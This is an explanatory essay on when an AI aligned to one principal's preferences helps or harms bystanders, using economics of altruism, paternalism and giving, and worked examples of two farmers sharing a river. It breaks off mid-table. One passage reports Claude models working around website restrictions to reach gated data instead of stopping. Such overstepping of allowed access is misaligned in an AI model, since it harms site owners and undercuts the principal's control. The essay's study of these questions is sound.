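# When aligning an AI to one principal's preferences benefits or harms third parties

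## The question and the economics it rests on

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. Most AI systems work for a principal, such as a user, a company or a government agency. A bystander, or third party, is anyone the system affects but whose preferences it doesn't directly serve. If an AI does exactly what its principal wants, and the principal wishes the bystanders well, will the bystanders be glad of it? Sometimes they will, and economists who study gifts within families and between donors and recipients have worked out many of the conditions that determine when.

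### Direct and social alignment

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes the same way. It added that a single AI very likely cannot be maximally aligned with any two people, because any two people want some things that conflict. Someone therefore has to decide whose ranking counts.

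In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society at large, so that the welfare of each person it affects counts. The word "alignment" is still used for both, and for other concepts too. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates several concepts called alignment, only some of which concern the social good.

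Direct and social alignment differ because of externalities. An externality is an effect on someone who did not agree to it and is neither compensated nor charged for it. Surveillance that intrudes on people's privacy is one of Korinek and Balwit's examples. A research tool that does far more for society than it earns for its developer has a positive externality. Economists call externalities that work through prices pecuniary. For example, if AI systems displace enough workers, wages fall even for people who have never dealt with an AI. For Korinek and Balwit, social alignment requires only the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose, which can leave some negative externalities in place. An AI that creates a great deal of value may well be worth having even if it eliminates some jobs.

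Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples concern a developer named Mark, whose recommendation model maximises user engagement on a social network and also increases political polarisation. In one, Mark learns of the polarisation and does not change course. They class this as a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved its assigned goal but harmed society. In the other, Mark is dismayed to learn of the polarisation. This is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system a goal narrower than what he wanted. The software and the damage could be identical in both examples, and only Mark's concern for other people differs. That concern makes the harm a mistake by his own standards, which a better aligned AI would avoid.

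Korinek and Balwit consider the limiting case of a perfectly altruistic operator, who counts another person's welfare as much as their own. Direct alignment would then be enough, because the operator's goals would match society's. But they warn that if the altruist is wrong about what society prefers, or society's preferences change, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator". They regard this as a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct the altruist. Better direct alignment makes it worse, because the AI then carries out the altruist's mistaken wishes more faithfully.

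The claim about the perfect altruist is close to true by definition, and few principals are perfect altruists. Most people care about others somewhat. Korinek and Balwit describe this concern as ranging from minor to perfect, but they do not work out what happens to bystanders when a principal falls in the middle of that range.

### Harm by disobeying and harm by obeying

An AI can hurt bystanders by failing to do what its principal wants. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Most of the cases arose when Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to the company's account in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*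 (2026).

Better direct alignment is the remedy for harm of that sort, but it doesn't help people whom an AI harms by doing what its principal prefers. In those cases, how bystanders fare depends on the principal's goodwill. "Obeying" here means serving the principal's preferences as a whole, which the model that dismayed Mark failed to do even though it followed its instruction.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows in a controlled setting how an assistant can harm a bystander by serving its user. The test worlds are small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes, which block people's paths. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to maximise only the user's "empowerment", a measure of how far a person's own actions determine where things end up some steps later. They then compared the bystander's empowerment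 with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids.

They also proved a condition under which such a loss must occur. It concerns actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least δ units each. If the trained assistant chooses η more of these than the reference assistant would, and the bystander gains at most ε from everything else, then the bystander loses overall whenever ηδ > ε. For example, ten extra actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by 2 units outweigh gains elsewhere of up to 15 units.

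That 27–96% range is wide, and on the same grids the frequency of harm changed sharply with the assistant's objective. A more capable assistant also did not always do more damage, so the harm is not simply a result of sharing a crowded space. But the assistant's objective gave no weight to the bystander's interests, and the simulated bystander never adapted to the assistant. The experiment therefore shows how faithfully serving one principal affects others when the AI disregards them, and leaves open how much a kinder principal would change the result.

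### Utility, with two farms on a river

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person likes better. If someone prefers tea to coffee, tea might get a 2 and coffee a 1. Private utility, written v, is how well off a person is by their own judgment, leaving out concern for others. Social utility, written U, ranks outcomes with that concern included. A father who gives his daughter the last slice of cake lowers his v and raises his U.

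Now take two farmers, Ana and Ben, who draw water from the same river. Ana is upstream and has an AI that runs her irrigation, so she is the principal and Ben is the bystander. Let each farmer's private utility be yearly income, in thousands of dollars, and let Ana's social utility be

U = 0.8 ln(v of Ana) + 0.2 ln(v of Ben).

The natural logarithm, ln, makes an extra dollar count for more when a person has fewer dollars. The 0.2 is Ana's goodwill weight, written α, and it equals the share she would give Ben if she could divide a sum T however she liked. She would give him the amount g at which one more dollar adds equally to her formula whether she or Ben gets it. That happens where 0.8/(T − g) = 0.2/g, so g = 0.2T.

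The AI can hoard the water, spare some for Ben, or share it according to where it helps the crops most. Without an AI, Ana irrigates clumsily and a fair amount of water runs down to Ben anyway.

| Outcome | Ana's income | Ben's income | Total | Ana's U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | 50 | 130 | 4.29 |
| Hoard | 150 | 20 | 170 | 4.61 |
| Spare | 140 | 45 | 185 | 4.71 |
| Share | 110 | 90 | 200 | 4.66 |

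Ana likes the sparing plan best, so an AI with perfect direct alignment carries it out. She prefers this plan even though she can make cash gifts, because if the AI hoarded the water and she then gave Ben 14, her U would reach only 4.64.

Three more terms from economics apply to the farms.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. The outcome without the AI is not efficient, because sharing gives both farmers more (110 and 90 against 80 and 50). Hoarding is efficient if the table lists everything feasible, since every alternative gives Ana less, but it leaves Ben with only 20. An efficient outcome can therefore still leave a bystander badly off. Whether an outcome is efficient also depends on what is feasible. If Ben can pay Ana, the sparing plan is no longer efficient, because sharing the water with a payment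 of 35 from Ben would leave Ana with 145 and Ben with 55.

The first best is the outcome the principal would choose if able to set everyone's actions. Ana's first best is to share the water, which yields the largest total, and then have Ben give her 50. She would end with 160 and a U of 4.80, and he would end with 40. She cannot achieve this alone, because Ben controls his own money. Ben does better under the sparing plan, which pays him 45.

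A normal good is something a person wants more of as they get richer. For most people, restaurant meals are a normal good and instant noodles are not. Another person's welfare can also be a normal good. Under Ana's formula, Ben's income is one, because she would give him 20 from a pot of 100 and 40 from a pot of 200.

### Three things to compare with

Endorsing an outcome means preferring it to some stated alternative, so whether a bystander endorses it can depend on the alternative. Three alternatives matter here.

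Ben rejects what Ana's AI does when the alternative is no AI, because he gets 45 with it and had 50 without it. This is the comparison to use when asking whether bystanders have grounds to object to someone deploying an AI at all. The result depends heavily on where the bystanders start. If Ben had been earning 30 before the AI arrived, he would endorse the same plan.

Ben endorses Ana's AI when the alternative is an AI serving a principal with no goodwill. That alternative would hoard the water and leave him 20, so Ana's concern gains him 25. Under simple conditions, a principal's goodwill never leaves a lone bystander worse off. The hoarding plan already maximizes Ana's own income, so she would not prefer a plan that was worse for Ben, since it would lower his welfare without raising her income. The argument assumes that Ana values Ben's welfare as he judges it himself, that Ben behaves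 the same way whichever AI he faces, and that he is the only bystander. With several bystanders, the AI might take from one to give to another.

Ben again rejects it when the alternative is an AI serving everyone's welfare, because sharing would bring him 90. Serving everyone's welfare is the standard of social alignment, and applying it takes a social welfare function, a rule that scores each outcome for society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit describe two well-known ones. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility, which amounts to adding up incomes when utility is proportional to income. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person. Sharing the river scores highest on both, with 200 on the utilitarian function and 90 on the Rawlsian one. Given these three plans, Ana also prefers sharing once her goodwill weight passes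 about 0.26, well below the 0.5 at which she would count Ben equally with herself.

The comparison with everyone's welfare is the hardest of the three to define, because welfare functions often disagree and so do people. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method of combining individual rankings, short of letting one person dictate, always yields a complete and rational ranking for society. They therefore use a partial ranking, under which an AI is socially aligned if it never contradicts the choices on which society broadly agrees. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a version that is easier to compute when each person's utility is a linear function of fixed features of the decision. The method is to find the policy with the highest total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any individual or group. The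 paper tests this on real human preferences about kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, among other problems. With a limit on harm, someone in Ben's position could require that any policy leave him with at least his original 50.

### The checks

The river example makes the simplifying assumptions that Ana wants for Ben what he wants for himself, that Ben does nothing in response, and that nobody else on the river has an AI. Real cases relax all three assumptions, and whether a bystander endorses the result depends on the following checks, taken in order.

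1. Does the principal's goodwill respect what bystanders want, or does it favour things the principal thinks they ought to have?
2. How much weight does the principal give them?
3. What do bystanders already have, and would the principal's preferred outcome leave them with less?
4. Do the bystanders care about the principal or about one another, so that a careless sum would count the same goodwill twice?
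5. How will bystanders who look after their own interests behave once they expect the principal's help?
6. Do they care about things besides money, such as leisure or control over their own affairs, that a transfer cannot easily replace?
7. Does the principal commit to a policy before bystanders act, or respond to what they have done?
8. Do other principals have AI systems of their own? *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) puts the difficulty in four words: "Alignment does not compose."
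9. If one of these conditions fails, which part of the situation can somebody change: the AI's goal, the principal's commitments, the bystanders' position or the rules around them all?

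## Find out whether the principal's goodwill respects what others want

In the river example, Ana wants Ben to have whatever he wants for himself, so her goodwill can't leave him worse off than if she were selfish. But much real goodwill doesn't follow the other person's wishes so closely. A father may want his grown son to quit smoking more than the son wants to, and a charity may prefer that a poor family buy food instead of a television. An AI that serves such people faithfully will pursue those wishes too. It helps to ask what a principal wants for bystanders before asking how much the principal cares about them.

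### Four kinds of concern

Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, calls person i purely altruistic toward person j if i's sympathy agrees with j's own view of how well off j is. This is preference-respecting altruism, and it has a simple form:

U_i = U_i(v_1, v_2, ..., v_n).

Person i's social utility rises with i's own private utility and never falls when someone else's private utility rises. If i has some goodwill toward everyone, it rises with each person's private utility. A pure altruist cares what Ben eats or does with his evenings only to the extent that it affects Ben's private utility. "Pure" describes the kind of goodwill, not the amount, so a principal who would give a bystander 1% of everything can be as pure an altruist as one who would give half.

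A paternalistic altruist's utility depends directly on particular things that other people have or do. If Ana cares about Ben's use of some health good, h, her utility becomes U_A(v_A, v_B, h_B). She may then favour a change that lowers v_B, provided it raises h_B enough.

Some people value the act of giving, a motive the economist James Andreoni named "warm glow" in 1990. If Ana has this motive, her utility is U_A(v_A, v_B, g), where g is the size of her own gift. Suppose her AI can either send Ben 10 of her money or find him a government grant of 15 that costs her nothing. If Ana were a pure altruist, she would choose the grant, which is better for both of them. With a strong enough warm glow, she prefers to send the 10, and Ben gets 5 less.

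An envious principal's utility falls as the bystander's v rises. Suppose v is income and Ana ranks outcomes by v_A − 0.5 v_B. She will then give up 10 of her own income for any plan that costs Ben more than 20. A selfish Ana would never do this, so envy is the only motive here that is reliably worse for Ben than indifference.

These motives can coexist in one person, and paternalism is the easiest to mistake for respect because both look like kindness. One test is whether the principal would replace help in kind with cash equal to its cost if the recipient preferred the cash. A pure altruist would, because the recipient could buy the same goods or something they like better, so their v would be at least as high. A principal who refuses usually cares about something besides v, or doubts that the recipient's choices would raise it.

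The principal may refuse for innocent reasons. They may be able to buy the goods more cheaply than the recipient can, or may fear that someone will steal the money. But whoever sets up the AI can ask the principal the question before the system acts, and can also ask for the reason.

### Cash, a gift in kind and a forced choice

Suppose Ben has 20 to spend, which is his income if Ana's AI hoards the river. He divides it between the health good, h, and everything else, c, and a unit of either costs 1. His private utility now depends on what he buys:

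v = 0.8 ln c + 0.2 ln h.

With these weights he does best by spending 80% of his money on c and 20% on h. Ana thinks he neglects his health. She would give c and h weights of 0.5 each and have him spend equally on both. The last column of the table shows each outcome's score under her weights.

| Outcome | c | h | Ben's v | Ana's score for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 16 | 4 | 2.50 | 2.08 |
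| Gift of 20 in cash | 32 | 8 | 3.19 | 2.77 |
| Gift of 20 units of h, no resale | 20 | 20 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| No gift, Ben's own 20 split equally by force | 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Ben prefers the cash and Ana prefers to give the health good, so she fails the cash test. Still, he is much better off with her gift than without it. When he spends freely, his v equals ln(total spending) − 0.50, so he would need 33 to spend to reach a v of 3.00. The gift cost Ana 20 and is worth about 13 to him.

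A small gift in kind would have been as good for him as cash. If Ana gives him 5 units of h, he stops buying his own, spends all 20 on c, and ends up with the same 80/20 split he would choose with 25 in cash. If she gives him more than 5 units, he would be better off with the equivalent in cash.

In the last row, by contrast, Ana gives Ben nothing and makes him divide his own money her way. His v falls from 2.50 to 2.30, which is as bad for him as losing about 3.5 of his 20, yet by Ana's score he has gained. She means well but harms him because she also has power over his choices.

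Coercion also costs her nothing here, while a gift costs her 20. A principal who cares too little to pay for a gift may still be willing to issue an order. If Ana adds cash and then controls how he spends the whole budget, she has to add at least 4.25 to leave him as well off as he was before.

### What donors and recipients choose

Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), in *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, ran something close to the cash test. They let people donate to a smoker with diabetes who was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the market price, so money was worth more to the patient than patches of equal cost. Yet people who could give patches donated 40% more on average than people who could give money. When donors could give either, more than 90% of the donations were patches. The pattern held in three further experiments that varied the framing, used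 food stamps in place of money, or used exercise in place of patches.

Paternalistic donors may therefore give more, so the recipient may have to compare a larger gift in kind with a smaller one in cash. In *Directed Giving*, Batista, Silverman and Yang (2013) asked people in Mozambique to divide a sum with the person closest to them outside their household, and they shared more when they could give in kind. Ben is better off with 20 units of the health good than with any cash gift below 13. If Ana would give 40% more in kind, as the patch donors did, her cash gift would be about 14.3, and Ben would still narrowly prefer the cash. If she would give only 10 in cash, the gift in kind would be better for him.

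Distrust of recipients may explain some of this. Devpolicy Blog's *Locally led or donor controlled* (2025) describes an experiment in which Australians resisted giving recipients control over foreign aid, even though the design accounted for each programme's impact and cost. The post suggests that "paternalistic altruists" may doubt recipients' competence to decide. In *Paternalistic giving*, Gangadharan, Grossman and colleagues (2018) found that donors preferred to give in kind, whichever of the studied motives they had, though the strength of this preference varied by motive.

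What recipients want is less uniform than the standard economic argument for cash implies. After a review of hundreds of studies on helping, Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping* concluded that people who receive help want to choose for themselves. They are more likely to resent paternalistic help and less likely to accept it. But given the choice, many of them choose goods:

- Most beneficiaries of a large Ethiopian safety-net programme wanted their payments wholly or partly in food, according to Hirvonen and Hoddinott (2020), in *Beneficiary views on cash and in-kind payments*. More of them wanted food when its price rose. Households closer to markets and financial services were more likely to want cash.
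- Khanal, Ghimire and Wagle (2024), in *Determinants of choosing in-kind benefits over cash*, offered 962 people in Nepal either 1,000 rupees (about $9) or goods worth the same amount, and about two-thirds took the goods.
- Across five experiments in Kenya and the United States, with 3,110 participants, Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024), in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, found that food-insecure people were less likely to accept money than food from a charity, partly because taking money felt more shameful.

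A principal should still ask recipients what they want. But an AI instructed to respect bystanders' preferences shouldn't assume they want cash. The test has to include the words "if the recipient preferred it", so that a donor who gives food to people who want food passes.

### What people do with power over others' options

A gift in kind adds to what the recipient has. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) instead studied people who could take options away from others, which is closer to the last row of Ben's table.

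In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants decided which of three payment plans a later participant could choose. Their own pay did not depend on what they allowed, and they could send advice, so they didn't have to remove a plan to express an opinion. One menu offered €15 in six months; €3 today and €10 in six months; or €5 today and €1 in six months. The later participant ranked all three plans without knowing which were available and received the available plan they had ranked highest, so removing a plan couldn't spare them the effort of resisting temptation.

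Interveners removed the least patient plan 32.7% of the time, the middle plan 11.6% and the most patient plan 5.1%. About 38% never removed a plan. Few wished the other person ill. When they could change a stranger's pay by €1 at no cost to themselves, 86.3% raised it and nine people lowered it. In rounds where they removed a plan, they described the shorter menu as better for the other person 65% of the time and as worse about a quarter of the time.

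Interveners seem to have removed options because they disapproved of impatience. In one variation, both payments came on the same day, and one was in an experimental currency whose exchange rate only the recipient knew. The decision had the same structure but did not involve impatience. The share of rounds in which interveners removed an option and called the removal helpful fell from 26.0% to 11.7%.

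Interveners used themselves as the model for other people. Among those who ever removed options, the most patient allowed the other person about €1 less today than the least patient did, out of a maximum possible difference of €5. Ambuehl and colleagues call this ideals-projective paternalism, in which people try to make others' choices fit their own ideals rather than protect others from mistakes they recognise in themselves. The interveners also expected other people to choose as they would, which made the restrictions misguided even by the interveners' own standards. Of the most patient quarter, 29.5% underestimated how often their restrictions would change what someone chose, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter.

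The sums were small, but the same people's views on real policy followed a similar pattern. Lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another country.

In a later stage, each intervener had to pick a single plan for the other person. Those who had never removed an option now projected their own patience about as strongly as everyone else. They had held back from interfering, but their idea of what was good for others was no more respectful. An AI often has to make this kind of choice on its principal's behalf. Ana's AI can't leave the water level to Ben, because any setting of the gates decides it for him. So a principal who would never order bystanders about can still impose a great deal on them through an AI that has to choose for them.

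### The case for overriding people, and the replies

The strongest argument for paternalism is that people make mistakes. Suppose Ben has a heart condition he doesn't know about, and would give c and h equal weight if he knew. The last column of his table would then be his own informed utility, and the forced split would raise it from 2.08 to 2.30. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether Ana is imposing her taste or seeing what Ben would want if he knew more. Preference-respecting altruism can allow for such mistakes if v stands for a person's well-informed judgment. But this requires a lot of trust in whoever claims to know what that judgment would be.

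If the problem is that Ben doesn't know something, Ana can tell him. Once informed, he would choose the equal split himself, and forcing him would add nothing. People seem to accept this reasoning. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) had participants decide whether to let a chooser pick between a lottery and a safe €15 or to impose an option. Giving choosers full information about the odds cut the rate of intervention by more than 60%. When interveners could pass on information, about 80% did.

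An intervener who controls a chooser's information may gain from the chooser's ignorance if it leads the chooser toward the option the intervener prefers. Grossmann found that people who liked one option, and believed that mistakes would push choosers toward it, were 13.4 percentage points less likely to inform the choosers. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1953 that true information cannot lower a decision-maker's own expected utility, so anyone who withholds it for a chooser's good needs some standard of that good other than the chooser's expected utility.

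Information helps less when the problem is weak self-control. In a field experiment by Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019), cigarette smokers overestimated their likelihood of future abstinence by more than 100%. A smoker can know about lung cancer and still misjudge whether they will abstain next month. Chorniy, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2025), in *Paternalistic Social Assistance*, model a government that divides a fixed budget between cash and food benefits. The recipients have trouble with self-control and may treat food benefits as a separate account from cash. In this model, the best share of food benefits is always above zero and never falls as self-control worsens. This is a serious argument against giving only cash, and a donor who gives patches to a smoker could appeal to it.

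One reply is to let people restrict themselves. Chaloupka and colleagues measured what smokers would pay for incentives that reward future abstinence, which work as a partial commitment. If Ben asks Ana's AI to keep him from spending more than 10 on c, enforcing the limit respects him. But someone who is overconfident about next month may see no need to ask.

Another reply is that people who restrict others' choices are often not correcting the error that would justify the restriction. If the interveners in Cologne had been worried about the lure of immediate money, delaying every payment by a week should have led them to restrict choosers less. They correctly expected choosers to be more patient under the delay, but restricted them at least as much.

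The evidence supports paternalism in gifts much better than paternalism by force. Chorniy and colleagues' planner chooses the form of a benefit, so a recipient who gets a somewhat worse form still gains. When a principal overrides choices that people make with their own resources, those people bear the whole loss from a wrong guess. The Cologne results suggest that wrong guesses are common and follow the guesser's own tastes.

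### What a better-informed AI changes

An AI could know much more about bystanders than the interveners in these experiments did. How much that helps depends on why the principal is paternalistic.

If Ana wants a high v for Ben but wrongly assumes that he shares her views on health, correcting her mistake solves the problem. Her AI learns that his weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and that he isn't ill, tells her, and she drops the plan. An AI with good direct alignment should tell her, because she would be dismayed to find out later. If she instead wants a high h, his true weights don't change her aim and only help the AI predict how he will try to get around her.

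Experiments suggest that people are somewhere between these cases. *Projective Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2019), an earlier version of the Cologne paper, reports that giving interveners information about other people's choices and mistakes changed how strict their restrictions were. The information did not weaken the link between those restrictions and the interveners' own preferences.

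Grossmann's model expresses this as a formula. An intervener values an option z at

W(z) = φU(z) + (1 − φ)V(z),

where U is 1 if the intervener prefers z and 0 otherwise, and V is the same for the chooser as the intervener sees it. A φ of 0 is full respect for the chooser's preference, and a φ of 1 ignores it. The estimates put φ at about one-third, even when interveners knew for certain what the chooser would have wanted with full information. In that condition the chooser's preference clearly influenced what they imposed, but their own had an effect of similar size.

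Interveners were also more willing to impose the safe option than the risky one. When both people preferred the safe €15, interveners imposed it 79.6% of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed it only 52.2% of the time. So a principal may shield bystanders from a risk that the principal would take and knows they would take too. An AI that learned its principal's wishes from such decisions would learn this caution too.

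These interveners saw a few facts on a screen. An AI that knows both parties well and can explain Ben's reasons might do more to change Ana's mind. The effect depends heavily on whether the AI also informs Ben. If it tells only Ana, she gains an information advantage over Ben and has more of an excuse to decide for him. Informing Ben too reduces his mistakes and weakens that excuse. Under direct alignment, the AI informs Ben only if Ana wants it to, and a paternalistic Ana may prefer that he not know.

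### Whether benevolence means giving people what they want

A principal with preference-respecting altruism, as Bergstrom defines it, can still act against other people's wishes, because the v in his formula leaves out their concern for others. Suppose Ana has 20 to give and Ben asks her to put it in his daughter's college fund. If Ana cares only about Ben's v, she gives it to him instead, and he has reason to be annoyed, because she has decided that only his own comfort counts as helping him.

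Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. If there are objective facts about what is good for a person, Ana can at least claim to be acting on them, though she may be wrong about what they are. But if what is good for someone depends on somebody's attitudes, she has only her own attitudes to weigh against Ben's, and insisting on them looks more like trying to get her way.

Serving every preference avoids the charge of imposing the principal's values but has other problems. Some preferences are cruel. Some concern things their holders will never hear about, and it is unclear how much satisfying those benefits anyone. If software can have preferences, someone could create millions of new preference-holders, and a principal committed to serving all of them would have to spend everything on goals nobody had reason to want. Excluding the cruel and pointless preferences would again require the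 principal to judge which ones deserve to count, so some imposition of the principal's values looks unavoidable.

Choosing which of someone's wishes to grant is still very different from acting against them. A workable minimum is that the bystander should prefer the principal's help to being left alone. The 20 units of the health good meet this standard because they raise Ben's v from 2.50 to 3.00, but the forced split does not meet it. Ana can give Ben something he wants less than cash and still meet the standard, as long as she doesn't make him worse off by his own judgment.

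The minimum protects Ben only if it is measured from the right starting point. Suppose Ana's AI offers to spare him some water on condition that he divides his income equally between c and h. If he accepts, he has 45 to spend on her terms, for a v of 3.11. If he refuses, the AI hoards the water and he is back to 20, for a v of 2.50, so he accepts. But before there was any AI, he had 50 to spend as he liked, for a v of 3.41. He has agreed to Ana's supervision only because her AI controls the river, so "left alone" has to mean his position before the AI controlled it.

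## Measure how much weight the principal gives to others

Ana's goodwill weight of 0.2 in the river example was an assumption. With a real principal, someone has to measure the weight, and it usually differs from one person to another. For example, a principal might share almost anything with a sister, a little with a neighbour, and almost nothing with a stranger abroad.

### What the measurement is after

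When there are several bystanders, the principal gives each a separate goodwill weight, α. Ana's 0.2 for "others" might consist of 0.15 for her sister, 0.02 for Ben and 0.0001 for each of 300 people further downstream. An AI that inferred Ben's weight from how she treats her sister would overestimate it more than sevenfold. The logarithms in her formula keep the weights constant as she gets richer, but this is an assumption, and her actual weights may change.

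A weight is also different from a gift. If Ana has income W and Ben has income y, she wants him to end up with α(W + y), so her cash gift is

g = α(W + y) − y,

or nothing if that is negative. Under the plan in which her AI spares some water, she has 140 and Ben has 45. She would want him to have 0.2 × 185 = 37, so she gives him nothing. Her bank statements would suggest that she doesn't care about him, although her AI has just given up 10 of her income to raise his by 25.

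Some comparisons don't require a number. *On pure altruism* (Dziewulski and Woźny, 2026) defines when one person is more altruistic than another. Suppose Carla might run the river instead of Ana. Carla is more altruistic than Ana if Ben likes Carla's choice at least as much as Ana's, whatever Ben's preferences and whatever options the two women face.

Their first theorem turns this definition into a test on pairs of options. Whenever Ben prefers one option to another, Carla must like it at least as much as the other if Ana does, and must strictly prefer it if Ana does. Carla, the more altruistic of the two, therefore sides with Ben whenever Ana does, and perhaps at other times too. Raising α in Ana's formula has this effect. With a weight of 0.3, Carla would prefer sparing to hoarding, as Ana does, but unlike Ana she would also prefer sharing to sparing.

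This definition leaves many pairs of people unranked. If Carla shares more water than Ana but runs noisy pumps at night, Ben may prefer Carla on water and Ana on noise. Dziewulski and Woźny also warn against measuring altruism by the size of donations. A more altruistic parent may give a child less pocket money and make up for it by choosing something for the household that the child likes better. Ana does something similar when she spares water but sends no cash.

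### What households give away

People who expect aligned AI to serve mostly selfish ends often point to household budgets. One version of the argument is based on a chart of US spending in 2019, in which voluntary gifts and charity make up 3.1%. The prediction is that people made rich by AI will still spend mainly on themselves, their families and their friends.

The figure comes from a government survey of what households buy, and newer data are close to it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) put "cash contributions" at 2.9% of household spending in 2024, or $2,292 of an average $78,535. The same series in FRED's *Expenditures* (2025) rose from $2,283 in 2020 to $2,755 in 2022 before falling back.

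But cash contributions are an imperfect measure of voluntary giving. They include alimony and child support, which a court may have ordered. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports averages of $781 to religious organisations and $322 to charities and other organisations, together only 1.4% of spending. The category also leaves out volunteering and what parents spend on children who live with them. The survey counts that money as the household's own consumption, though much of it reflects the strongest goodwill most people have.

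The main weakness of spending data is that gifts depend on what everyone else does. Someone who wants poor families to have more may leave helping them to the government or to richer donors. Their own gifts would then be small even if they placed substantial weight on poor families.

### Dividing money with a stranger

A dictator game removes that complication. The experimenter gives one person a sum of money, often around $10, and that person decides how much to pass on to a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, which pooled results from more than a hundred papers, found that dictators gave away about 28% on average and that more than a third gave nothing.

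Twenty-eight percent is about ten times the share that American households spend on cash contributions. Part of the gap may come from the options people have in the experiments. In most dictator games, the most selfish option is to keep everything, but some experiments also let the dictator take money from the other person. Engel found that this option made no significant difference. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked his results and found them robust, except that the option to take had a large and significant effect. In John List's 2007 experiments, far fewer people gave anything once they could take. An AI can usually take from bystanders as well as give to them, as Ana's can with the water, so the games that allow taking are the closer comparison.

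The weight people give to others can also depend on the recipient. In *Are Women More Generous Than Men?*, Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2020) collected raw data on 15,016 people from 53 studies. Women gave 2.3 percentage points more than men to anonymous individuals and 10.9 points more to charities. A weight measured with one kind of recipient may therefore poorly predict the weight given to another, and the error can differ between groups of people.

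Reading the 28% as a goodwill weight has a deeper problem. Suppose a dictator and a stranger each own $50,000, and the dictator has a weight of 0.28 on the stranger. An extra dollar adds 0.72/50,000 to the dictator's social utility if the dictator keeps it and 0.28/50,000 if the stranger gets it, so the dictator should keep all $10. If the stranger owned only $5,000, the dictator should give away all $10. Neither case calls for giving $2.80, because $10 is too little to change whose extra dollar adds more to social utility. People who split the money must be treating it as separate from their other wealth, perhaps following a norm about sharing windfalls, so we can't infer from the split how they would divide everything they own.

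### Parents and their grown children

Economists have tested goodwill on a larger scale by looking at the incomes of whole families. If parents and grown children shared their resources as an altruistic parent would want, how much each consumed wouldn't depend on who held the money. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff (1992) tested this prediction in *Is the Extended Family Altruistically Linked?*, using a long-running US survey that covers both generations, and strongly rejected it. People who held more of the family's resources consumed more. The 1989 working paper of the same title found this even among rich parents with poor children.

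In *Testing Parental Altruism*, McGarry (2000) looks directly at gifts, using the example of a parent who has $200 and a child who has $50. The parent gives the child $50, which leaves them with $150 and $100. If the parent's income were one dollar lower and the child's one dollar higher, the same division would still be possible, and the parent has already shown a preference for it over nearby ones. So the parent should cut the gift to $49.

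The formula for g gives the same result. An extra dollar of the parent's income raises the gift by α, and an extra dollar of the child's lowers it by 1 − α. Moving a dollar from parent to child therefore lowers the gift by α + (1 − α), or one dollar, whatever α is. So the test of whether parents behave like altruists of this kind doesn't depend on how altruistic they are.

They failed it badly. *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, 1997) found that moving a dollar from a child to parents who were already giving raised the gift by less than 13 cents, because gifts rose by about 5 cents for each extra dollar the parents had and fell by about 8 cents for each extra dollar the child had. No single weight α fits both effects, since α is 0.05 if it equals the first and 0.92 if 1 − α equals the second.

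That could mean that parents give for other reasons, such as paying for a child's company or help. But McGarry points out that even a perfectly altruistic parent could fail the test, because a child's income this year helps predict the child's income in later years. When a daughter's pay drops, her parents may expect her to need help next year as well, so they save part of what they would otherwise have given her now. The gift then rises by less than a dollar. In McGarry's model, the shortfall disappears only if one year's income does not help predict the next year's.

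Norwegian records support this explanation. In *Insuring Labor Income Shocks*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2025) matched population data on parents and their adult children. Parents drew down an average of 35 cents of liquid wealth for each dollar a child lost temporarily. When the loss was persistent, they instead saved an extra 19 cents per dollar, apparently to fund later gifts. They hardly responded when a child's income rose. Parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to do this. The evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers inferred gifts from changes in parents' savings.

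Direct records of payments give a much lower figure. *Bailing out the Kids*, a study of transfers at Denmark's largest retail bank, estimates that when people in the bottom tenth of incomes lose an additional dollar, family and friends replace about 7 cents of it, and much less for people who earn more. Fagereng and colleagues suggest that bank records miss cash gifts and bills that parents pay directly. Most of the recorded help came from parents and a little came from siblings. This fits the idea that weights drop quickly outside the closest relationships, although parents are also usually richer and can better afford to help.

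### Giving instructions to a machine

Everyone in these studies acted in person. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what changes when people act through a machine. Participants saw ten private die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them, instructing it in one of three ways.

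| How the participant acted | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
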